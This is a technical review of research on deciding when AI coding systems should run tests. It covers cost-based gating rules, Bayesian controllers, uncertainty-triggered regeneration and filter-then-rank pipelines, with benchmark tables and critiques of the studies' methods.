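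The same result applies to code. Suppose a program has an 80% chance of being correct, a test gives the right verdict 90% of the time, running it costs 1, and withholding the program costs 10. It is best to ship the program untested if an error would cost less than 20, test it if an error would cost between 20 and 320, and withhold it untested above that. A pass still leaves a 2.7% chance of an error, so when an error is expensive enough, shipping after a pass is not much better than withholding. A perfect test at the same price would be worth running if an error would cost more than 15.

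Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle. In simulated tasks with tools, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action.

### What a test really costs

For short functions, running all the tests usually takes a fraction of a second, so a gate can save very little time. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) timed each step in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, and the table shows the median times in seconds. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, except on SWE-bench, where the figures pool five models on only four tasks.

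| Benchmark | Writing the program | Asking a model to judge it | Public tests | Full tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 2.2 | 1.14 | 0.037 | 0.02 |
| MBPP+ | 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.063 | 0.05 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 7.6 | 1.74 | 0.062 | 0.30 |
| SWE-bench | 10.0 | – | – | 1.9 |

Public tests are the few tests that a benchmark shows to the model. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, they took slightly longer to run than the full tests, even though they are meant to be the faster option. The likely reason is that starting a process takes longer than running such short programs. Using a model to judge the code took more than 50 times as long as running the full HumanEval+ tests.

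The SWE-bench median covers two very different cases. In 25 runs, the tests failed in under a second. In 35 runs of the heavy suite for Requests, a Python library for web requests, the median was about 672 seconds, or 67 times as long as writing the change, so a gate could save much more time on those runs.

Even on one benchmark, the processor time needed for testing depends on how researchers run the tests and which programs they test. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) estimates 20 to 30 seconds per program for LiveCodeBench, roughly a hundred times the figure in the table. The programs came from a 3-billion-parameter model, and each test could run for up to 15 seconds, so programs that were slow or never finished may account for much of the difference.

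Besides taking time, running a project's tests requires an environment with the right language version and libraries, which someone has to build and maintain. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Run or Not to Run* that this work grows with the number of projects. Test output also fills up an agent's context, the text it rereads at each step.

Lin and colleagues measured how much coding agents gained from running tests, using 100 tasks each from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark, and SWE-bench Verified. On Verified, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 67 tasks when it could run code freely and 64 when the researchers told it not to run tests and left out the projects' libraries. Running code freely took an extra 661 seconds and about 104,000 tokens per task, or about six hours and 3.5 million tokens for each additional task solved. The difference of three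 tasks was not statistically significant, so the true figures could be very different. For Codex with GPT-5.2, the restrictions made no difference to running time on Verified.

The small benefit makes sense if the results rarely changed what the agents did. Depending on the agent and setting, 81–100% of the commercial agents' failed attempts had passed the agents' own checks, so those checks gave the agents no reason to fix the code.

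### A controller that chooses its next check

Before running the full tests on a program, a system can run checks that use fewer resources. Papamarkou and colleagues built a controller that decides at each step whether the next check is worth the resources. It keeps a running estimate of p, the probability that the current program will pass the full tests, starting from the model's usual pass rate on the benchmark.

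The controller has three cheap checks: whether the code parses, whether it passes the public tests, and whether a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5 by default, judges it to be correct. After each result it updates p by Bayes' rule, using the shares of right and wrong programs that passed the same check in a set of examples with known outcomes. It can also have the program rewritten, which changes the estimate to

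new p = p(1 − break rate) + (1 − p)(fix rate).

The break rate is the share of correct programs a rewrite breaks, and the fix rate is the share of incorrect programs it fixes. If p = 0.30, the break rate is 5% and the fix rate is 15%, a rewrite raises p to 0.39.

At each step the controller compares the expected value of four actions:

- **Run the full tests:** pR − c, after which the process ends.
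- **Run a cheap check:** the average value of the position after the result, minus the cost of the check.
- **Rewrite the program:** the value of the position with the new p, minus the cost of writing.
- **Stop:** 0.

Running the full tests is better than stopping only if p exceeds c/R, so the controller follows the verified-only rule. The value of a low-cost check depends on what the controller would do after each result. If p is 0.40, the full tests cost 50 and a correct program earns 100, running the full tests loses 10 on average. Now suppose the controller can first run a public test that costs 2 and passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones. The program has a 0.44 probability of passing. A pass raises p to 0.86, and running the full tests would then earn 36 on average after their cost. If the program fails, the controller stops. This plan earns 14 on average after all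 costs, so adding the public test makes the task worth doing.

The greedy version looks one step ahead and treats every rewrite as a fresh attempt with the usual pass rate. The planning version looks three steps ahead and uses the measured rates at which rewrites fix wrong programs and break correct ones. The planning version did clearly better than the greedy one only where a rewrite repaired at least about 15% of wrong programs.

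They tested both on six models: GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The nine benchmarks were LiveCodeBench at three levels of difficulty, MBPP+, HumanEval+, SWE-bench Lite, SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of bug-fixing tasks, HumanEvalFix and CodeContests. The usual pass rate ranged from 5% to 96% across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark.

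The researchers then varied the cost of the full tests and the reward, and recorded which policy earned the most in each of 7,020 cases. The results fell into three broad regions:

| Cost of full tests ÷ reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.1 | Run the full tests on every program |
| About 0.1 to 1 | Run them only if the program passes the public tests |
| From about 1 | Let the Bayesian controller decide |

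When the full tests cost very little relative to the reward, skipping them saves little and risks losing a correct program. In the middle cost range, a good public test is usually enough to decide whether to run the full tests, so the controller and the simple gate mostly make the same choices. The boundaries of these ranges also depend on the pass rate, since testing every program breaks even when the ratio of test cost to reward (c/R) equals that rate. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, with a pass rate of about 17%, the controller came out ahead once the full tests cost about 20% of the reward.

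### Why the controller wins when tests are expensive

The controller's advantage in the last region is smaller than it sounds. If the full tests cost at least as much as the reward, pR − c can't be above zero even for a program that is certainly correct, so no policy can make a profit and the best one stops immediately. A controller that does so beats every policy that keeps running tests, but it delivers no verified programs.

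The SWE-bench results suggest that the controller never ran the tests. The researchers set the reward at 100 and the cost of the full tests at 90, so the tests were worth running only if the code had more than a 0.90 probability of passing. On SWE-bench Lite with Claude Haiku 4.5, the controller earned 67.3 more per task than testing everything. If 17 of the 75 held-out tasks passed, testing everything would have lost 67.3 per task, and never testing would have earned zero, which is 67.3 more. The gains for the other five models also match never testing, each for a whole number of passes between 12 and 35. The comparison did not include a policy of never testing, so it doesn't show whether the controller did anything more.

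The pass rates on SWE-bench were also low because the models wrote each change in a single attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 43% of the Verified tasks this way, compared with 67% as part of Claude Code in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

When the researchers set the cost of the full tests at 5, the controller made little difference on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, where it scored the same as testing everything. On LiveCodeBench, the planning version scored between 2.6 points lower and 4.0 points higher per task than testing everything, on a scale where a correct program scores 100. The greedy version scored 7 to 19 points lower for five of the six models on the medium problems. A cost of 5 is still high for short functions. It is half the cost assigned to writing the program, whereas running the tests on HumanEval+ took about a hundredth as long as writing the program.

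The reward of 100 was chosen for convenience, not measured. If a working fix saves a developer an hour and waiting for the heavy test suite wastes 11 minutes, the ratio of time wasted to time saved is about 0.18 rather than 0.90. It would then make sense to test any change with a better than one-in-five chance of being right.

How much a quick check can help depends on how well it separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Papamarkou and colleagues measure this as the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of incorrect programs that pass. A value of 1 means the check is perfect, 0 means it is useless, and a negative value means it is misleading.

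| Benchmark | Code parses | Public tests | Model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | −0.05 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.99 | −0.10 to 0.67 |
| MBPP+ and HumanEval+ | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.44 |
| HumanEvalFix | 0.01 to 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.98 | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Lite and Verified | 0.09 to 0.83 | – | 0.00 to 0.80 |

The public tests were the best check on most benchmarks, but SWE-bench has no public tests separate from its full tests. The middle region in the table of policies is therefore based on short programs with an assumed cost, and nobody has shown that using public tests to decide when to run the full tests works on projects where the full tests are actually slow.

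This measure also leaves out how much a pass raises p. A check that passes half of the correct programs and none of the incorrect ones scores 0.5, and so does a check that passes all of the correct programs and half of the incorrect ones. A pass from the first check proves that the program is right, while a pass from the second raises p only from 0.50 to 0.67, which would not justify full tests that cost 90% of the reward.

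For the experiments with both controllers, the researchers had each model write three programs per task in advance and recorded the result of every check. When a controller called for a rewrite, it got the next program, which the model had written without seeing why the last one failed. The study therefore measures how well the controllers choose among existing attempts, and gives little evidence about how they would guide an agent that learns from its failures. Two rival methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, did rewrite their programs in response to failures, so the comparison with them is less direct.

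The estimate of p can also serve as a confidence score for an agent that makes its own decisions. The researchers computed it for an agent running gpt-oss-20b and measured how much average quality improved as they removed the programs with the lowest confidence scores, on a scale where 1 is ideal. The estimate scored 0.87 on average over medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, while the probability of the program's text and the share of earlier checks passed each scored 0.80. On the medium problems alone, the share of checks passed did slightly better than the estimate (0.84 against 0.82).

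### Searching for one program that passes

When the aim is to find one program that passes, however many attempts it takes, a system can write many candidates, score them using little compute, and run the full tests only on the highest-scoring ones. Dughmi and colleagues work out when a candidate is worth testing.

Let J be the average cost of finding a passing program from scratch, and h the probability that the candidate just written will pass. Discarding it leaves the system back at the start, with J still to pay. Testing it costs c, and with probability 1 − h the system is back at the start anyway. Testing is therefore better when

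c + (1 − h)J < J, which means h > c/J.

This is the verified-only rule with J in place of the reward, because finding a correct program saves the cost of continuing the search. The difficulty is that J itself depends on the threshold. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the best threshold τ is the only solution of

c × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × g,

where g is the cost of writing and scoring one candidate and E is the average over candidates. The search then costs c/τ on average, and no other way of ordering the steps, such as saving candidates for later, can do better.

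Suppose that half of the candidates pass with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.1, that writing one costs 1, and that testing one costs 10. If τ lies between 0.1 and 0.6, only the better half contributes to the average:

10 × 0.5 × (0.6 − τ) = τ, so τ = 0.5.

The system should test only the better half of the candidates, at an average cost of 10/0.5 = 20 per success. A direct calculation gives the same answer. Each candidate costs 1 to write and, half the time, 10 to test, for an average of 6. The probability that a candidate is tested and passes is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the average cost per success is 6/0.3 = 20. Testing every candidate would cost 11/0.35, or about 31, per success.

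The better policy writes more programs (3.3 on average instead of 2.9) but runs fewer tests (1.7 instead of 2.9). Testing everything would be the best policy only if a test cost less than 40% as much as writing a program. The full tests on HumanEval+ would easily meet that condition, since they took about 1% of the writing time.

In practice, nobody knows h for a new task. The researchers' algorithm, ADAP, uses only the ranking of the scores:

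1. Write a batch of programs and score them.
2. Add them to the programs that are still untested, and rank them all by score.
3. Test from the top until one passes or the round's limit is reached.
4. If none passes, start a new round with a larger batch and a higher limit.

If writing a program costs 1 unit and testing one costs 10, the system writes 8 programs in the first round and tests up to 6. It writes 32 more in the second round and tests up to 12, then writes 64 more in the third and tests up to 24. Easy tasks therefore end quickly, and the system spends large amounts only on hard ones.

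ADAP's average cost is provably at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge of the task. This bound is too loose to be of much use in estimating real costs, but it holds for every task and every price of testing.

The proof assumes that a program with a higher score is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower score. Some assumption like this is necessary. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of program, and only one kind is correct. Each kind has a different score, but the scores don't show which kind is best. Writing a program costs 1 and testing it costs 1,000. If a system is told which score marks the correct kind, it writes about 100 programs and tests one, at a total cost of about 1,100. Without that information, it tests about 50 kinds before finding the correct one, at a cost of about 50,000. The researchers prove that, without any restriction on how scores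 relate to correctness, the penalty for lacking this information can grow in proportion to the ratio of test cost to writing cost.

Not every score meets this assumption. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's wrong programs had a higher average token confidence than its correct ones, so that score might rank wrong programs above correct ones. Dughmi and colleagues instead used CodeScaler-8B, a model trained to score code without running it. For the average problem, it ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 86.5% of the time.

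Their coding experiment used medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote 512 programs for each. The table shows averages, again with a writing cost of 1 and a test cost of 10.

| Policy | Programs written | Programs tested | Cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest budget, chosen in hindsight | 92 | 9 | 180 | 100% |
| ADAP | 140 | 61 | 748 | 100% |
| Same budget for every problem, at ADAP's cost | 426 | 32 | 746 | 88% |
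| Same budget for every problem, large enough to solve all | 473 | 332 | 3,788 | 100% |

ADAP cost about a fifth as much as the single budget that solved every problem, and about four times the minimum possible in hindsight. Its advantage over a single budget grew as tests became more expensive. A single budget cost 3.3 times as much as ADAP at a test cost of 1, and 6.7 times as much at a test cost of 30. A policy that sorted the problems into ten difficulty levels and gave each level its own budget cost less than ADAP at every test cost, but it required knowing the pass rates in advance.

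These figures cover only the 83 problems, out of 329, for which at least one of the model's 512 programs was correct. ADAP stops only when a program passes, so on most of the other problems it would have gone through all 512 programs and returned nothing. A real system would need a limit on how many programs it tries, and its success rate would fall below 100%. The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, testing each program as soon as the model has written it.

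### Leaving the decision to the model

An agent could in principle decide for itself whether a test is worth running, without a separate controller. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, starting with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model could guess a box or open one to check, which reduced the prize's value by a known factor. When the prompt gave only the rules, the model's moves matched the paper's reference policy in 23% of games. When the prompt also gave the probability that each box held the prize, they matched in 94%. With the probabilities but without step-by-step reasoning, they matched in only 20%.

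The researchers then had the model write code to read a data file whose format it didn't know, such as which character separated the columns. It could check one detail of the format at a time or run its code and see what happened, and each action reduced the final reward. Without stated probabilities, the model always checked the format before running any code, even when running code reduced the reward only slightly. Training it with reinforcement learning on the final reward did not change this.

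A small classifier then estimated the format from the file's name, and the researchers put its probabilities in the prompt. With these, the model sometimes ran its code without checking the format first, and did so less often when failed runs carried a larger penalty. The average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it. The trained model's accuracy fell slightly, from 99.7% to 99.1%, so the gain came from doing fewer format checks.

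## Does using uncertainty to trigger tests work in experiments?

Experiments show that testing programs with low confidence scores and replacing the ones that fail raises accuracy, but replacing low-scoring programs without testing them usually lowers it. It is still unclear how much testing only the low-scoring programs reduces the effort compared with testing every program, because the most direct study didn't measure this. A few experiments on related decisions compared using uncertainty to decide when to take a resource-intensive step with taking that step always or at random, and their results are mixed.

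### Five scores on three small models

The study that addresses this question directly is *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, by Rakasi and colleagues. It first measures how five scores correlate with passing the tests on HumanEval. The paper introduces two of these scores. The entropy ensemble gives the model several rewordings of the same prompt, then combines the average token entropy with how much that entropy varies across the rewordings. The semantic entropy probe uses the model's hidden states to predict whether its programs for a task would behave in many different ways.

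| Model | Mean token entropy | Stated confidence | "P(True)" | Entropy ensemble | Semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.416 | −0.327 | 0.842 | −0.631 | −0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −0.234 | −0.090 | 0.782 | −0.476 | −0.475 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −0.216 | −0.114 | 0.303 | 0.021 | −0.416 |

A good uncertainty score has a strong negative correlation with passing, and a good confidence score has a strong positive one. The negative correlations for stated confidence are therefore hard to interpret. Either the researchers reversed the scale, or the models were more confident in their wrong programs than in their correct ones.

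To compute "P(True)", the researchers had the model write several programs for each task, ran the tests on all of them, and took the share that passed. This is different from the score usually called P(True). It appears to clearly outperform the other scores, but a score made from test results will naturally correlate with them, and a gate can't use it to save test runs. The paper's plots of this score also name two models that are not in the table, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the last two figures in the "P(True)" column may belong to them.

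None of the other scores worked well for all three models. The entropy ensemble was the best for Llama but useless for DeepSeek. The researchers chose the semantic entropy probe for their gate because it adds the least computation. They had trained it to recognise high entropy rather than wrong code, so it would tend to miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Three ways to act on the score

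In every version of the system, the baseline is a single program from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The researchers compared three ways of responding to high uncertainty:

- **Blind regeneration.** The model writes new programs, with some randomness, until one has low uncertainty. After five attempts the system returns the least uncertain program.
- **Regeneration with tests.** The model writes new programs until one passes the tests, with the same limit.
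- **Adaptive decoding.** The probe makes its prediction before the model writes any code. If uncertainty is high, the model switches to a slower way of writing that compares alternatives at uncertain tokens.

The evaluation used 31 held-out HumanEval tasks and 155 BigCodeBench tasks. The table shows Pass@1 and, in brackets, the time per task as a multiple of the baseline's.

| Model and benchmark | Baseline | Blind regeneration | Regeneration with tests | Adaptive decoding |
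|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HumanEval | 39% | 29% (4.6×) | 45% (4.4×) | 42% |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 81% | 77% (4.1×) | 87% (1.9×) | 77% |
| DeepSeek, HumanEval | 61% | 58% (4.6×) | 87% (2.4×) | 55% |
| Llama, BigCodeBench | 27.1% | 23.9% (3.0×) | 36.8% (5.9×) | 25.2% |
| Qwen, BigCodeBench | 29.7% | 25.8% (3.6×) | 37.4% (5.0×) | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek, BigCodeBench | 18.1% | 23.9% (2.5×) | 38.1% (5.0×) | 18.7% |

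Blind regeneration lowered accuracy in five of the six settings, by 3 to 10 points. Regeneration with tests raised it in all six, by 6 to 26 points. Adaptive decoding lowered it in four of six. (The paper's text gives five of six for HumanEval alone, but its table has only three HumanEval settings, and accuracy fell in two of them.)

On HumanEval, regeneration with tests was also faster than blind regeneration for every model. For Qwen, it took 7.7 seconds per task instead of 16.9. This is probably because passing the tests ends the loop, whereas blind regeneration can continue even after the model writes several correct programs if the uncertainty score stays above the threshold. On BigCodeBench, regeneration with tests was slower, presumably because the models often used all their attempts without passing.

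### Why blind regeneration lowers accuracy

One formula explains the negative result. Let f be the share of programs that the gate flags, a the share of flagged programs that were already right, and g the share of their replacements that are right. Then

change in accuracy = f × (g − a).

Suppose the gate flags 30 of 100 programs, and 18 of those 30 are correct. If all 30 are replaced and only 15 of the replacements are correct, accuracy across the 100 programs falls by 3 percentage points.

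The net figure combines the programs that regeneration repairs with those it breaks. Suppose a replacement is right two times in three when the original was right, and one time in four when the original was wrong. Blind regeneration breaks 6 of the 18 right programs and repairs 3 of the 12 wrong ones. If the system tests the 30 programs first and replaces only the failures, it keeps the 3 repairs and breaks nothing. With the same gate and the same model, accuracy rises by 3 points instead of falling by 3.

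A better gate wouldn't necessarily solve this. Many uncertainty scores work partly by detecting hard tasks, and on a hard task the replacement will probably be wrong too. Even if a perfect gate flagged 40 programs, all of them wrong, replacements that were right 10% of the time would fix only 4. Blind regeneration helps most when the model can usually do the task and the flagged program was an unlucky attempt. It can also help when few of the original programs are right, since few right programs can be lost. This may be why DeepSeek improved on BigCodeBench, where only 18% of its original programs were right.

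Other research has found similar damage. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites several studies in which models broke code that already passed its tests, either by refining it without running it or by acting on a reviewer's edits. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small code models did worse when the prompt repeated their failing program and added nothing else. Adding relevant facts about the task reversed the drop. The paper does not establish whether the failing code or just the longer prompt caused it.

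Tests prevent this damage only if they are correct. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a LeetCode problem on which the first program passed both the public and the hidden tests but failed generated tests, which would have triggered a needless rewrite. The paper's system avoids this by scoring the reference programs it derives tests from and discarding tests from any program that scores below 0.95.

### What the study does not show

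The samples are so small that one HumanEval task is worth 3.2 points. On that benchmark, Qwen and DeepSeek each solved one fewer task with blind regeneration, and Llama and Qwen each solved two more with testing. The totals across all six settings are more reliable. Out of 558 attempts, the baseline solved 172, blind regeneration 165 and regeneration with tests 242. The gain from testing is much too large to be luck, but the harm from blind regeneration might be luck. A method that was equally likely to help or hurt would lower accuracy in at least five of six settings about 11% of the time.

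The gain from testing was also almost guaranteed, because Rakasi and colleagues used the same tests to guide the corrections and to grade the results. The system kept every flagged program that passed those tests and had several more chances to replace the ones that failed. A pipeline in real use wouldn't have the grading tests, and Menet and colleagues found that a model's own tests can be a much poorer guide.

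The researchers conclude that the practical value of uncertainty scores probably lies in deciding when to run tests. This may be true, but their experiment doesn't show it, because they did not try testing every program or testing the same number chosen at random. They also don't report what share of programs the uncertainty gate flagged for testing. DeepSeek wrote 12 wrong programs on HumanEval and the system repaired 8, so the gate must have flagged at least those 8, but a gate that flagged every program would also have flagged them.

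With tests this reliable, using confidence scores to choose which programs to test can't be more accurate than testing them all. It can only save time, and skipping HumanEval's tests saves almost none because they run so quickly. Testing everything would have taken longer mainly because it would have found more wrong programs to replace.

### When the costly step can do harm

Taking an extra step only when confidence is low can be more accurate than always taking it, if the step sometimes makes the result worse. *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the extra step is a more careful way of predicting a test's expected output. Llama-3.1-8B writes 20 ordinary programs for a task, and the system runs them on a test input and takes the most common output as the expected output. If fewer than 80% of the programs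 agree, the model writes 10 more programs designed only for that input, and the system uses their most common output instead.

The researchers used the resulting tests to rank five candidate programs per task. The table shows how often the best candidate came first.

| Use of the costlier method | HumanEval tasks | MBPP tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.8% | 59.8% | $0.058 |
| When agreement is below 80% | 62.5% | 61.6% | $0.065 |
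| Always | 63.1% | 58.5% | $0.077 |

On HumanEval, the gate used the more compute-intensive method for 38% of inputs and gained 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 from using it on every input. Using it on a random 38% of inputs should gain about 1.3 points, so agreement does seem to identify the inputs that need more work. But the advantage over random choice is only about two tasks, and Lee and colleagues did not run a random gate for comparison.

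On MBPP, the gate did better than always testing or never testing. One task was to divide two whole numbers and round down. For the input 10 and −2, all 20 ordinary programs gave the right answer, but the program written for that specific input added a stray minus sign. Because the ordinary programs agreed, the gate kept their answer.

Extra reasoning can do the same kind of harm. UnCert-CoT, the method in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), measures uncertainty at the start of each new line of code. When uncertainty is high, the model writes several chains of reasoning, each followed by code, and the system keeps the code with the highest confidence. When it is low, the model just writes the line. UnCert-CoT uses no tests while the model is writing.

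With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, UnCert-CoT raised the pass rate on HumanEval from 48.1% to 56.1%. On MHPP, a set of 210 harder Python problems, its best version raised the pass rate from 24.7% to 26.2%. The paper reports this as a 6.1% improvement, which is relative and amounts to about three more problems. Another table in the paper lists the same baseline as 23.3%. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gain on HumanEval was one task.

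Limiting the added reasoning to lines where the model was uncertain made a difference. When Zhu and colleagues set the threshold below 0.1, so that the model reasoned before almost every line, it did worse than with no added reasoning. They explain that needless reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In one of their examples, the model replaced a correct search over all combinations with a greedy shortcut that could miss the best one.

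*UA-ChatDev* (Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong, 2026) uses uncertainty to trigger a web search. The system simulates a software company in which agents play roles such as programmer and tester. If an agent's message is more uncertain than about 90% of past messages that led to working code, the system searches the web before continuing. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised the share of programs that ran without errors from 77.9% to 85.9%, and an overall quality score from 0.578 to 0.649. With Gemma 2 9B, the share rose from 79.4% to 84.0% and the score from 0.557 to 0.596.

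The comparison removed the trigger and the searches together, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty was a good signal for when to search. The quality score is the product of completeness, the ability to run, and the similarity between the code and the task description, so it doesn't measure correctness. The full Qwen system took about 306 seconds per task, compared with 148 for the original ChatDev.

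### When running the code takes hours

A gate can save much more when each program trains a machine-learning model. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on nearly 500,000 past runs to predict what a program will print, including errors and its validation score. The model's confidence score is the probability it gives to the most likely outcome, either a clean finish or a particular type of error. At each step, an agent writes four candidate programs, uses the predictions to choose or build one, and runs it only if confidence is low. Regardless of confidence, the system always runs a program whose predicted result is the best so far, and never runs one that it expects to time out.

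The experiments used 17 past machine-learning competitions, with Qwen3.5-9B writing the code and a 12-hour limit per attempt. Using uncertainty to trigger tests cut the time spent running programs by 30–40% for all five search methods. The average leaderboard position rose for four methods and fell slightly for the fifth, but only one of these changes was clearly larger than the noise. Attempts still lasted up to 12 hours because the agents used the saved time to explore more programs.

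Ko and colleagues also included a control that most studies lack, a gate that ignores confidence and decides at random whether to test, with 50% probability. They compared the two gates over eight hours, using a search method that picks the best of four candidates. The row without a gate comes from an earlier set of runs, so it is less comparable.

| Gate | Hours spent running programs | Average leaderboard percentile |
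|---|---|---|
| None | 6.10 | 39.5 |
| Random | 5.54 | 47.4 |
| Confidence | 4.49 | 47.2 |

The confidence gate used 19% less running time than the random gate and did equally well. The researchers take this as evidence that the saving comes partly from which runs the gate skips. But the random gate wasn't set to use the same running time, and a random gate that skipped more runs might have done just as well. The random gate also scored nearly 8 points higher than no gate, which suggests that most of the benefit came from skipping some runs, regardless of which ones.

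Programs that the model expects to succeed take a median of 115 seconds to run, compared with 3 seconds for those it expects to fail. At the threshold the researchers chose, the gate would skip 99.6% of the running time of expected successes in their held-out data, so its decisions about these long runs hardly depend on the confidence score.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system in which a model compares two programs and states its confidence before the agent decides what to run. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent reached its results six times as fast as a standard one and scored 6% higher. A modestly accurate predictor can therefore be useful when a single run may take up to nine hours, although much of the gain may come from considering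 3.2 times as many programs.

### Using the score after a check

A pipeline can also run a check first and then use a score to decide whether to trust a passing result. Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging*, using scripts for OpenROAD, a program for designing computer chips. Their check reads a script without running it, looks for errors such as using a part of the design before fetching it, and sends faulty scripts back for repair.

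Some scripts pass this check and still crash, so the researchers compute an uncertainty score from three signs: calls to functions that don't seem to exist, earlier repairs that made little progress, and calls that the check had no information about. Including the third is sensible because a pass is weak evidence that a script works if the check covered only part of it.

Filtering out the uncertain scripts cut the share of approved scripts that failed from 20.0% to 6.7%. The paper calls this share the false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of bad scripts that get approved. The paper's figure is one minus the precision. The results don't include a sample size for the filter, and 6.7% could represent as few as 1 failure among 15 approved scripts. They also don't include how many working scripts the filter rejected, so it may have achieved its precision by rejecting many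 of them.

In this study, a script counts as successful if it runs without an error within 120 seconds, even if it changes the wrong part of the chip.

### The comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give every policy the same programs. The researchers would have a model write one program per task and several replacements, run two separate sets of tests on all of them, and record the results and running times. One set would guide the policies and the other would grade them. They could then replay each policy on the recorded data:

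| Policy | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Test nothing | Shows the accuracy of the original programs |
| Test everything | Shows the most that these tests can achieve, and the full cost |
| Test a random share | Shows what the same number of tests achieves without a score |
| Test what the gate flags | Shows what the score adds |
| Test only the wrong programs | Shows what a perfect gate would achieve |

The random policy should use as much testing time as the gate, not just as many tests, because slow tests may be concentrated in certain tasks. All the policies should have the same limit on replacements. The researchers should choose the threshold using different tasks from the ones they report results on, and count the time needed to compute the confidence score.

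Experiments should report the share of programs flagged and count repaired and broken programs separately, as *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) does for code repair. If two policies had different outcomes on 6% of tasks, an experiment would need about 500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between them, while Rakasi and colleagues had 31 tasks on HumanEval.

The choice of tasks could determine an experiment's result. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) notes that research on dividing up computation rarely examines which workloads benefit. It cites a method that saved 0–10% on a full set of chat prompts, but 25–40% on a subset of the most and least variable ones. A fair experiment would therefore use an ordinary mix of tasks from projects with slow test suites. The gate would have to catch more errors than random testing in the same time, and save enough time compared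 with testing everything to justify the errors it misses.

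## How are scores and tests combined across several candidates or models?

A pipeline that generates several programs for one task has to choose among them. It can use a few tests to discard bad candidates and a score to rank the rest, or it can add the test results to the score. It can also start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one only when the first model's programs do poorly on tests.

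These arrangements build on two older methods. CodeT (2022) has a model write both programs and tests, then picks the program that does best on the tests. LEVER (2023) trains a separate model to rank programs using the results of running them.

### Filtering, then ranking

Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write 128 programs for each problem in four Python benchmarks. Their pipeline has three steps:

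1. Run every program on the first few of the benchmark's tests, and discard those that fail.
2. Have a trained scorer read the task and each remaining program, and give the program a number.
3. Return the program with the highest number.

The scorer is a small language model that learned from pairs of right and wrong programs for the same problem. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(s₊ − s₋),

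where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the right and wrong programs and σ is the logistic function. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, so training teaches the scorer to rank programs for one task, not to estimate the chance that a program is right.

The table shows how often the top-ranked candidate out of 64 was correct and how many programs each method processed per second. The scorer has 1.5 billion parameters.

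| Method | CodeContests | Programs per second | HumanEval | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 6.3% | 23 | 81.4% | 64 |
| One test, then scorer | 16.9% | 58 | 86.0% | 63 |
| Ten tests, then scorer | 18.1% | 66 | 90.1% | 73 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 121 | 92.5% | 651 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 | 96.0% | 22 |

The abstract reports a speed 11.64 times that of full testing, with 8.26% lower accuracy. The accuracy loss is relative, equal to about 4.3 percentage points, and matches the average over three benchmarks and two sizes of scorer.

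Even one test helps a lot, because the scorer misses small bugs that show up as soon as the code runs. For example, some programs use "/" (ordinary division) where they need "//" (whole-number division). This bug appeared in 2.9% of the CodeContests candidates and in 3.4% of the scorer's top 16, so the scorer did not penalise it. Orlanski and colleagues also note that the programs removed by tests had an average rank of 65 out of 128. This is weaker evidence, at least for CodeContests, because ten tests removed 90–97% of the candidates there, and the average rank of so large a group would be near the middle under almost any ranking.

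After ten tests have filtered the programs, the scorer adds little. Returning the most common surviving program was nearly as accurate as using the scorer on CodeContests, more accurate on HumanEval, and faster on both. The scorer was more useful with a 14-billion-parameter generator, raising accuracy on CodeContests from 25.8% to 28.1%.

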